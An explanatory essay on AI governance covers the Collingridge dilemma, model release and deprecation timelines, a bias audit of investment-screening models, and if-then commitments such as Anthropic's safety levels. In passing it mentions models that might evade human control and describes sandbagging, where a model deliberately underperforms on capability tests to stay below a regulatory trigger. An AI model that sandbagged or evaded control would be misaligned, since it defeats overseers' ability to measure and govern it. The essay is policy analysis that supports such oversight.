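# Whether each new generation of AI models reopens the window for governance

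## The Collingridge dilemma and the claim that new models reopen the window

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early in its life, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described the problem in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. Writers on regulation have cited it ever since, and they now apply it to artificial intelligence, where companies replace their models within months. Some people infer that each new model gives governments another early stage, and so another chance to set rules before the technology becomes hard to change. Others answer that only the model is at an early stage, because the same companies build it and the same customers use it.

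### The dilemma and Collingridge's remedy

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) works through Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how manufacturers built cars and how people used them, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the reliance on a fuel that runs out. Today the harms are well known, but changing the car is slow and expensive because the roads, refineries and commuter suburbs that grew up around it would have to change too. Entrenchment is the state in which so many people, firms and investments depend on a technology that changing it is slow, expensive or politically blocked. The early window is the period before entrenchment, when change is still cheap and those who would resist a rule are still weak.

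To avoid a harm, then, people have to know that it is coming and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought that most attempts to escape the dilemma tried to improve the forecasts and were doomed to fail. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that nobody can prove a decision right in advance, and that people can only find out that it was wrong and correct it. So he advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake costs little and can be undone quickly. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

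Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that a system of many small units leaves more room for manoeuvre than a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. When nobody knows what a remedy will cost, options with low fixed costs are safer because a mistake wastes less money. However, small units lose the economies of scale that big ones would bring, and Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive.

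Croy's main objection is that if nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could estimate what it would cost to monitor it either. This makes the advice to take the most correctable path hard to apply in the early years for which Collingridge meant it. Croy also doubts that early ignorance is usually so complete. The car was new in 1908, but an electric car in 1990 was much less so, and people could forecast its consequences far better. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere in between, where consequences can be partly predicted, and that the sensible policy is to keep some correctable options under development without insisting that all of them be correctable.

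Genus and Stirling draw from Collingridge three sources of inflexibility in a technology besides the build-up of dependence. The first is competition between firms or countries, which narrows the field because everyone races to perfect the same design and nobody explores others. The second is dogmatism, which protects the technology because experts and organisations with a stake in it avoid criticism of it. The third is scale, which slows any response. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure all make it more expensive to find out late that a decision was wrong. Collingridge worked this out using cases that included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle, in which energy planners forecast rising demand and build supply to meet it, consumers adjust to the new supply,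 and demand then rises as forecast.

The record since 1980 is better than the strongest form of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, distinguishes the knowledge needed to choose a response to a risk from the capacity to carry it out, and finds cases where one made up for a lack of the other. Many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants, so regulators understand the danger even when the technology is new. In nuclear power and civil aviation, the ways a system might fail are hard to calculate, but a small number of competent organisations run the facilities, and almost everyone accepts strict control. The article places artificial intelligence among loosely defined technologies that share one name but carry very different risks, which are harder to regulate because rules easily target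 the wrong things.

### Models, weights, training and release

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. These numbers are called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Training is the process that sets the weights. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across much of the internet, and further training shapes how it answers. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides when to release, change or withdraw it. A model is released when the developer opens it to outside users, either as a service on the developer's own computers or by publishing the weights. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best capability available at the time. A new model generation is one that clearly raises that best capability, whatever its version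 number.

Writers who apply Collingridge to AI often skip these distinctions and treat AI as one technology with one early stage. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) does this, as does *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book by Matthijs Maas on the global governance of AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma is worse for AI than for most technologies, because firms keep deploying AI in high-stakes sectors and critical infrastructure, where people may recognise the bad consequences only after serious harm. Treating AI as one technology implies a single early window for governance that then closes, as in the title of the Centre for Future Generations' *The Closing Window for AI Governance*.

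### The argument that the window reopens

Anyone who thinks that the window reopens has to change the unit, and apply the dilemma to each model separately. The argument then runs like this:

1. Developers replace their frontier models within months.
2. At any given moment the next model is still untrained, or at least unreleased, and nobody relies on it.
3. A rule that someone writes now can bind that next model.
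4. So the early window recurs with each model generation.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction from several writers, each of whom supplies part of it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), comes close to premise 2. It says that the next generation of models, trained with far more computing power than any before, might be able to help design chemical weapons or evade human control, and it calls the probability ambiguous but high enough to justify targeted regulation. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, starts from a similar judgement that even the most powerful models of 2024 could not yet pose catastrophic risks, but their successors might. Karnofsky proposes if-then commitments, rules made in advance that require a model with a certain capability to have certain safeguards.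 An essay in the JOLT Digest, the online companion of a Harvard law journal, extends the idea to statutes, whose safety requirements would tighten as models grow more powerful. Together, the two proposals cover premise 3.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, used much the same premises to argue for waiting. He published *The Timing of AI Regulation* in Hyperdimensional in 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. The bill would not have covered any model then available to the public. Ball took this as a reason to hold off, because if later models turned out to be dangerous, "there will be time to update public policy". He thought that doubting this required believing that models will leap from nearly harmless to catastrophic, that nobody will control them properly, and that governments will do nothing during the 6 to 18 months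 in which this happens. He found the leap believable and the rest unlikely. The federal government had imposed sweeping controls within weeks during the pandemic, and he thought it could seize an AI company's computers outright under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry.

Ball's policy therefore needs the window to stay open after the danger has become visible, which is when Collingridge expected it to shut. Karnofsky's needs less, because a rule written ahead of the model uses the period before anyone depends on it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, share Ball's dislike of early, detailed rules but think he has the lead times wrong. A government takes years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, and if it starts only once the risks are unmistakable, the moment for a proportionate response "will likely have closed".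 Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that reportedly found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. They judge that releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have broken no law. That is some evidence against waiting, since the capability existed by April 2026 without a rule to cover its release.

Governments have an advantage with AI that they lacked with the car. In 1908 no country had lived with mass car use, so there was no experience of its wider effects to learn from, whereas large numbers of people have already used, tested and abused the predecessors of a new frontier model. If the window reopens while knowledge accumulates, governments can act early and with a better idea of the effects, which eases both sides of the dilemma. Until recently they could also roughly predict the next model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining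 Frontier* (2025) describes how researchers had measured the rise in performance with the inputs to training, which allowed governments to foresee the next generation and prepare. The paper also reports growing evidence, which others dispute, that this method of improvement is running out. If it is, governments would lose those forecasts.

A weaker point in premise 2 is its assumption that the next model is a separate object with a clear beginning. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers update the weights of existing models almost weekly. Winter and Bullock add that under the EU's AI Act it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. An article in Lawfare considers future models that keep learning from each user after release, in which case there might be as many models as users. Frequent small updates are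 in one way what Collingridge wanted, since the developer can correct a mistake within days. But a rule that applies "before release" depends on there being a distinct release.

### The reply

The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. What resists a rule is the developer, together with its chips, its staff, its customers and its deployment channels (the routes by which a model reaches users, such as an app or a cloud service).
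2. These persist when the developer replaces one model with the next.
3. So the resistance to a rule is already in place when each new model arrives.
4. So the early window does not recur. It opened once, when the industry was young.

This argument is also a reconstruction. Ball (the same Dean Ball) and Ramakrishnan state premise 2 most clearly in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They call the companies "a far older and more stable structure" than the models and expect the companies to change far less quickly. They do not conclude that the window has shut. They want rules to apply to companies according to features such as research spending, because legislators can keep track of a company more easily than a model.

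The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, offers support for premise 1. It argues that a handful of firms control the cloud infrastructure, data and labour that AI needs at scale, and that they have shaped the direction of research for over a decade. Its *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* emphasises computing power, the need for which has driven developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic into partnerships with Microsoft and Amazon. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains how such entrenchment could block a rule. By the time people understand a technology's harms, groups with an interest in its continuing have "accreted around the technology", and they fight the controls. The reply holds that these groups form around the company rather than the model.

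Step 3 is the weakest part of the reply. A company's persistence does not show that it will resist every rule, or that it will win. A developer might accept a condition on a product it has not built more easily than one on a product that earns its revenue today. Persistence also makes developers easy to find, and there are few of them (Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States). Aviation and nuclear power were governable partly because they had few companies, though hardly anybody opposed strict control of those industries in principle.

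The example of the electric car supports both sides. It needs no petrol, which removes one of the car's worst problems, but it still runs on the same roads between the same suburbs. Someone who wanted to regulate exhaust fumes and someone who wanted fewer roads would disagree about whether 1990 was early.

### Three conditions

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the window is open", which can mean at least three things:

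- (a) Lawmakers, or the developer in the case of a voluntary rule, can settle the rule before the developer trains or releases the model.
- (b) Few people depend on that model yet.
- (c) Those who would have to comply cannot block the rule.

Those who think the window reopens mean (a) and (b). Their premises concern when a model is created and when people start to rely on it, not who can stop a rule. Ball is a partial exception, since his faith in a frightened federal government amounts to a claim about (c). Those who give the reply mainly mean (c). They also dispute (b), because customers carry over from one model to the next, but they can fully accept (a) without weakening their argument.

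Condition (a) is harder to meet than it looks, because a rule can come early and still regulate the wrong thing. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, describes how European legislators first aimed the AI Act at finished applications, then added provisions on general-purpose models at the last minute, before the technology changed again. He doubts that conditional laws solve this, because the test that triggers one will be either too vague to give companies any certainty or so specific that a developer can train its model to score low on it.

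Condition (b) has the opposite fault, because it is too easily met. Nobody depends on a model that nobody has used, so the condition is nearly always true before release, and it proves little until we know how long it stays true. If a hospital's software calls a developer's service and the developer replaces the model behind it overnight, the hospital depends on the new model from the first morning. It depended on the service all along, and the model was a replaceable part of that service.

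Condition (c) is political. Meeting it takes more than persuading companies, because a rule also needs someone willing to push it through. Leicht points out that lawmakers get little credit for a law designed to have no effect for years. But opponents of regulation can lose. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, though Leicht thinks the fight was closer than the tally.

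SB 1047 met some of the conditions more clearly than others. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, its supporters chose this threshold to catch the generation after GPT-4 and Claude 3. Because the bill covered no public model at the time, it fully met (b) and was as early as (a) could require. But it may have been poorly aimed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have escaped the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the same month, so it was never tested. Whether the veto counts as a failure of (c) depends on how much the companies' opposition influenced him, which the veto alone does not show.

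## How quickly models are replaced, and what a new one replaces

Condition (b), that few people depend on the next model yet, helps governments only if it lasts for a while after release. How long it lasts depends on how quickly customers move to a new model and how easily they can leave an old one.

### Time at the top and time in service

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from more than 50 tests into one figure for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

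Those 17 models represent fewer than 17 generations, because Epoch counts any increase in the score, however small. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, a model from the same family. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 against 150.0, and the margin of error on each score was several points. Epoch also recalculates the index as it adds tests, so the order can change afterwards. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but another edition of Epoch's table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Turnover did not slow over the summer. In early September, the top two models on a separate index, from Artificial Analysis (2026), were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both newer than any model in Epoch's count.

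The leading model changes more often than the leading company. Based on the scores in Epoch's table, six models took the lead after GPT-5, up to April 2026. Five were also OpenAI's, and the other was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which led for 23 days.

A model stays on the market after it loses the lead. The table below gives the time from a model's release until its developer stops serving it through its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call the model. The release dates come mostly from Epoch. The withdrawal dates come from OpenAI's lists, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's changelog for its Gemini models. Dates from 11 December 2026 onwards are announced dates.

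| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | under 4 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 months |
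| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 20 Nov 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 26 months |

A model typically leads for weeks and stays on sale for a year or two. The first premise of the argument that the window reopens is that developers replace their frontier models within months. This is true of the leading model but mostly false of the models customers are using on a given day, many of which are a year old.

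Even the longer figure is short by the standards of regulation. If a government exempted all existing models from a new rule (grandfathering) and these lifetimes held, nearly all the exempt models would be gone from the three companies' services within about two years.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do not follow this pattern. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, dropped the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-per-use service in May 2026, but anyone with a copy can still run it. Even when a model is withdrawn, its successor can usually do the same things, and Ball estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a given capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year.

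### Changes between releases

Even a model with a fixed name and a published retirement date may change while it is in service. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines the documentation and contracts of six companies that serve models. It distinguishes version drift, in which the company keeps the same model but changes how the model is delivered, from product drift, in which the company puts a different model behind the same name.

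On 1 July 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter, a clear case of version drift. OpenAI acknowledges that the changes it makes to the configuration of its computers a few times a year can alter a model's output. Google, by contrast, has sent every request for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026, so customers who changed nothing have a different model. Four of the six companies also offer general names that they point at newer models over time, and Mistral warns that users of its general names may see changes without notice.

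Some updates also change the weights, as Ball noted of the near-weekly updates at frontier companies. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* defined "legacy" models as those that "no longer receive updates", which implies that current models do.

Several of these changes alter how the system behaves, though none amounts to a new generation. A safety test tied to major releases would miss them. Legal definitions differ on whether such changes create a new model. The developer can also undo a repair or introduce a fault without anything outsiders would recognise as a release.

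### What a new model sets afresh

A new model has new weights, but developers do not always train them from scratch. Developers made the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 by training an existing language model further at large scale, so part of the older model carries over into the newer one.

A developer has to rebuild some safeguards for each new model, such as its training to refuse certain requests. A filter that runs outside the model, like the one added to Fable 5, takes less work to move to the next one. Only the trained-in safeguards give a regulator a fresh start, because nobody yet knows how well they work in the new model.

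The terms of access change too. Anthropic no longer lets customers adjust the randomness of its newer models' answers, a setting many programs relied on. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have trained further on their own data, so customers lose that work. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at an introductory price meant to last until the end of December 2026, but replaced the model in October.

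The customer's software, the job it gives the model, and the instructions the customer wrote for the old model mostly stay the same, though those instructions may work worse with the new one. It is harder to say whether test results are replaced, because the old ones still exist and people may keep relying on them.

### Facchini's audit

Facchini measured how far a test result carries over by imitating a venture capital fund that uses a language model to screen start-ups. The model read a pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The name signalled gender and one of six origins, and the university was either famous (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less so (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged each of the 216 resulting profiles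 25 times.

The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. Facchini repeated it in September 2026 with newer models from the same developers, one model from Anthropic, and GPT-4.1, the only one of the original four still available under its old name. Five weeks later he ran it again with six different pitches. The three rounds covered five developers over 13 months and used 248,400 calls.

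By the second round, Google had shut down its 2025 model, Mistral had retired its own, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service that Facchini used. GPT-4.1's answers had also changed. The extra money it gave founders from the famous universities fell from 0.47 standard deviations in 2025 to 0.37 in 2026, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names over white American ones disappeared.

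The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is weaker than these figures suggest. Facchini tested nine effects of this kind, and together they differ between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). But none of them does so individually under his stricter test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample instead of the thousands of calls. The 2025 records do not show which model answered, so he cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4.1 or served a different model under that name.

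The finding on the successors is firmer. Every model favoured founders from famous universities, in all 16 runs on the original pitch, and the effect held in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the third round, though its size and form varied. The gap in funding rates between the two groups was 7 percentage points for DeepSeek's 2025 model and 33 points for its successor. Among founders who got money, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

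Facchini tested the old and new models on the same day only for OpenAI, and the difference in the university effect between them was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For the other three developers, the tests were a year apart, so the passage of time may also explain the differences. Some of the change may also be noise, since the effect in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same name.

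Facchini's explanation is that developers train their models on similar text, in which investors have typically rewarded famous degrees, so each new model learns the preference again. He does not claim that the preference is unfair, and chose it because it is large and every model shares it. The preference recurs, but the measurement applies only to one model on one date. Once the developer retires or alters that model, the figure describes something that nobody is using, and a reader could not tell this from the figure or the new model's answers. Facchini developed this theory after seeing the first two rounds, and he treats them as consistent with it rather than as a test of it.

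New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, and it accepts the result for up to a year. No company that Facchini examined promises a year's notice before it withdraws a model, so a model could be withdrawn while its audit is still valid. Google promises no notice for its stable models, Anthropic promises 60 days, and OpenAI and Mistral promise six months. Mistral gave three months for the model in the audit. OpenAI gave three months for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, although its policy allows less than six only for safety or compliance reasons, and Facchini found that it gave no reason for GPT-4.1. Anthropic has kept to its 60 days in its recent retirements, but that promise appears in documentation it can edit and not in its commercial terms.

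All this weakens one advantage governments have with AI, which is that many people have already used the predecessors of each new model. In Facchini's data, the predecessors were a good guide to which founders the next model would favour, but a poor guide to how strongly it would favour them or whether it would do so through the decision to invest or the amount invested.

### Attachment to a single model

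Some customers refuse to switch when a better model arrives. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI restored access, which LPCentre attributes to the confusion caused by the sudden removal. These users wanted GPT-4o in particular, since the same app offered them its successor. VentureBeat called it a "fan favorite" when it reported that OpenAI would also close part of the API access. The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, until 13 February 2026, when OpenAI removed it, according to remio. OpenAI will stop serving the remaining versions to developers in January 2027.

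Businesses have more practical reasons to stay with older models. Remio describes companies spending hours re-testing instructions that worked on GPT-4o but gave different results on GPT-5. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer using both models in live products worried that the only newer ones were still previews. Google had planned to retire both models on 17 June 2026, and later moved the date to "not before October 16, 2026". In September it closed them to new users but let past users continue "until further notice". Google cited computing capacity, but the effect was to exempt people who already depended on the old models.

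OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, published a usage study which found that some customers stay with the model that first solved their task. One of OpenRouter's investors co-wrote the study, and investors in AI have an interest in showing that customers are loyal. People who choose a service for switching between models are also an unusual sample, though they are probably less loyal than most, if anything. Users can also become attached to a model's voice. In November 2026, one user on OpenAI's community forum asked the company to keep two old speech models because "familiar voices matter".

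Anthropic has gone furthest in accommodating this. It retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 but still offers it to all paying subscribers of its app, and to developers on request. It has not promised the same for other models, though it has committed to preserving the weights of its public ones. An AI company could therefore often bring back a model it has retired.

These cases show that a single model can become entrenched, but only weakly. Companies have postponed a withdrawal or made an exception, but they have still withdrawn model after model from paying customers, in Anthropic's case at two months' notice. A hosted model comes close to the easily corrected technology that Collingridge wanted. But the developer has the power to correct it, and a government that wanted a popular model withdrawn would face the protest that OpenAI faced, without a successor of its own to offer.

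### How long condition (b) lasts

How many people depend on a new model soon after its release is largely determined by who chooses the model, the customer or the developer. Google's changelog gives the intervals for cases in which the developer chose. On 19 May 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash and made the general name "gemini-flash-latest" point to it the same day, so anyone whose software used that name depended on the new model within hours. Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to its successor 18 days after the successor's release, and requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash 36 days after the newer model's release.

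Customers who ask for a dated version switch to new models more slowly. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, to the remaining users of Claude Opus 4.5, who have until 22 January 2027 to switch. Some may not do so until four months after the release.

Condition (b) therefore stops holding a few hours to a few months after release. A government that starts writing a rule only after seeing how people use a model will nearly always be too late for that model, and the developer will probably have released another by the time the rule is finished.

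## How if-then commitments bind a model that does not exist yet

When a rule is written before a model's release, nobody has yet measured what the model can do. An if-then commitment avoids this problem by naming a capability instead of a model. The first model to come near that capability falls under the rule, whatever its developer calls it.

Karnofsky helped METR, a non-profit that works on AI testing, develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that developers now publish. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer works through one example in full, in which a model could act as an expert adviser to someone making a chemical or biological weapon.

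### Karnofsky's example, step by step

Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that could replace these experts would give their knowledge to anyone with access to the model.

A company or regulator first names the tripwire capability that triggers the rule. In the example, a model has this capability if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. Karnofsky suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000, six months and no relevant expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. He does not specify the amount of damage in the primer. A few months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for threats with a real possibility of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial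 likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. He also wanted tripwires only where the safeguards are hard to build, because a developer can adopt easy ones immediately.

Then someone has to find out whether a model has the capability. Nobody can run the direct test, which would be to see whether untrained people succeed in making a weapon more often with the model than without it. Testers therefore use easier tasks, such as answering questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly at these is unlikely to manage the harder job, but one that does well may still be no help in making a weapon. Testers also have to try to get the model's best performance, because a model that looks harmless may do better with different instructions or extra tools. Developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Safety Institute run these tests.

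Karnofsky leaves a safety margin because testers can miss things and models keep improving. The "then" part applies once tests suggest that the capability is near, even without proof that the model has it. In a voluntary scheme, the developer judges how near is near enough.

The fourth step is to set the safeguards. In the example, the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice, and may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get hold of them. Both safeguards are necessary because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A red team, a group of testers who try to break the safeguards, approves the release method only if they fail. For storage, Google DeepMind and Anthropic referred to guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, on the security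 needed against different kinds of thief.

If the developer cannot provide these safeguards, it must not release the model or even store it until it can. In practice it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, since a finished model has to be stored somewhere. In 2024 most of the people who could check this worked inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to keep their boards informed and said they intended to commission outside audits.

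Karnofsky did not expect this to be enough. He wanted companies to try out the rules first, independent auditors and industry standards to follow, and regulators to make the workable rules compulsory, perhaps from about 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues for a middle course in which governments force companies to write commitments and keep them but let the companies decide the content, on the grounds that nobody yet knows enough to put particular tripwires into law.

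### Why the design suits fast turnover

People who disagree about when a danger will come can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who expects an AI model that can advise on weapons within a year will expect the commitment to produce strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such a model will never come will expect to pay for some testing and little else. Ball, who wanted to wait until the danger appeared, could accept the commitment on those latter terms without giving up his doubts.

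Agreeing early also gives governments time they would otherwise lack. Transformer supposes that legislation might take 24 months if lawmakers started only when a model crossed a tripwire. At the rate Epoch AI recorded between early 2024 and mid-2026, about 15 models would take the lead in that time.

The commitment also has little or no effect on existing products. Anthropic (2023) stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, did not change its current products or their uses. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. This is some evidence that developers accept conditions on products they have not built, but little evidence that they will keep to those conditions, because a promise about a distant model is easy to make.

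The last advantage is that if-then commitments help companies plan. A safeguard such as secure storage takes a long time to build, so a company that starts when the model is ready will be late. A company that has named the tripwire can estimate when its models will reach it and hire accordingly. Around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic reported that its security and other safety teams had needed to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

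### Anthropic's rule for the level after next

Anthropic's 2023 policy included rules for models that did not exist yet. It sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. The policy also described the capabilities that would put a model at ASL-3 and the safeguards it would then need. Anthropic promised to define tests for ASL-4 "before we first train ASL-3 models", and to continue this way up the scale.

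Anthropic could not enter a new level until it had defined the one after it, so there would always be rules for the next level. It did not define every level at once because it expected the definitions to go out of date.

One safety level can cover several model generations. Anthropic (2026) dates its first use of ASL-3 safeguards to May 2025, which means that ASL-2 lasted for 20 months and covered several generations, including Claude 3 Opus. In this case, preparing for the next level meant planning several models ahead.

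Anthropic's policy commits the company to defining capabilities and tests for ASL-4. The accompanying announcement also promised to write the ASL-4 safeguards before reaching ASL-3. Under the policy, if a model came close to a level that was not ready, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the level and put its storage safeguards in place. OpenAI had a similar rule for Critical, its highest category of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its instruction to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Neither company had written the full rule for its most dangerous future models, but each had said that work would stop without one. This gives a developer a strong reason to finish the rule, provided that its staff believe work would stop.

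Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was looser. It named dangerous capability levels and listed possible safeguards, but left the company to match them case by case. A developer with such a framework can define every capability level in advance and still have to decide most of its response when a model reaches one.

Anthropic also promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. As a safety margin, it aimed to design the tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous. If a model only just avoided triggering one test, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next. That is still less than sixfold, so Anthropic would see the warning and could pause in time.

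Anthropic promised to run further tests every three months to catch improvements from extra training or new tools. The rule could therefore apply to a model that changed gradually, without anyone having to decide whether it counted as new.

The calculation assumes that someone can measure the margin. In an October 2024 entry in its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It judged the risk small as long as capabilities rose smoothly with computing power. But Leicht expects some changes in method to raise capabilities very suddenly, and a margin based on computing power would give little protection against such jumps.

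Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, whereas version 3.0, from February 2026, specifies them only for the next one. Anthropic now regards rules for more distant levels as too rigid.

### Leicht's objections to conditional law

Leicht expects conditional laws to fail because their triggers will be either too vague or too easy to game. A law that leaves the decision to an expert panel is too vague, while one that names a specific test is too easy to game. The worst way to game a test is sandbagging, in which a developer makes a highly capable model underperform on purpose to stay outside the law.

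Karnofsky's best answer to the problem of vagueness is the limit eval, the hardest test of a capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons adviser, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task of the same difficulty. If it succeeds, no practical test could show the model is safe, and the developer should act on the strong possibility that it has the capability. The description of the danger can then be fairly general, because the limit eval shows how hard a test has to be. Simpler tests only need to check for something the model would have to do to pass the limit eval.

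Anthropic's 2023 policy partly addressed gaming. Under the policy, a model counted as ASL-3 if further training costing less than 1 percent of the original training could bring out the dangerous capability. A developer could not avoid the classification by training the model to refuse, since anyone could almost certainly remove that training within the same budget.

Both answers have weaknesses. Limit evals are slow, and Anthropic found in 2026 that long studies of biological risk ended only after more powerful models had come out. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not confidently call them safe, though the results did not prove them dangerous. The test that best meets Leicht's objection is therefore poorly suited to models that developers replace within months. The 1 percent rule works only if the tester looks hard for the capability, and Anthropic admits in its log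 that some of its early tests left out basic techniques for finding it.

Anthropic applied the safeguards despite the uncertainty. A vague trigger can work for a developer that treats doubt as a reason to act, but a law also has to cover developers that would prefer a low score. Leicht's objection still applies to them unless independent testers can examine the model without its safeguards.

Leicht argues that lawmakers get little credit for a conditional law, but this is less of a problem if the law imposes some duties right away. Transformer points out that developers would have to write a plan and test their models regularly from the start, and lawmakers could claim credit for both. Leicht supports modest duties of this kind but thinks they make a poor campaign, because they look tiny next to the danger that politicians invoke to justify them. SB 1047 suggests that he overstates the problem,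 since California's legislature passed the bill although it covered no existing public model. However, that is one bill in one state, and Leicht accepts that conditional rules suit subjects that few voters are watching.

### Rewriting the promise

One weakness of voluntary commitments, compared with laws, is that the companies that make them can change them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that developers design the commitments, define the risks, choose the tests and revise the result on their own. By July 2026 the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed nine versions in under three years.

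Many of the changes were clarifications, but others loosened a rule just as it was about to constrain the company. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, and the next version of the policy doubled the interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, when the company first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the standard for storing model weights, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause.

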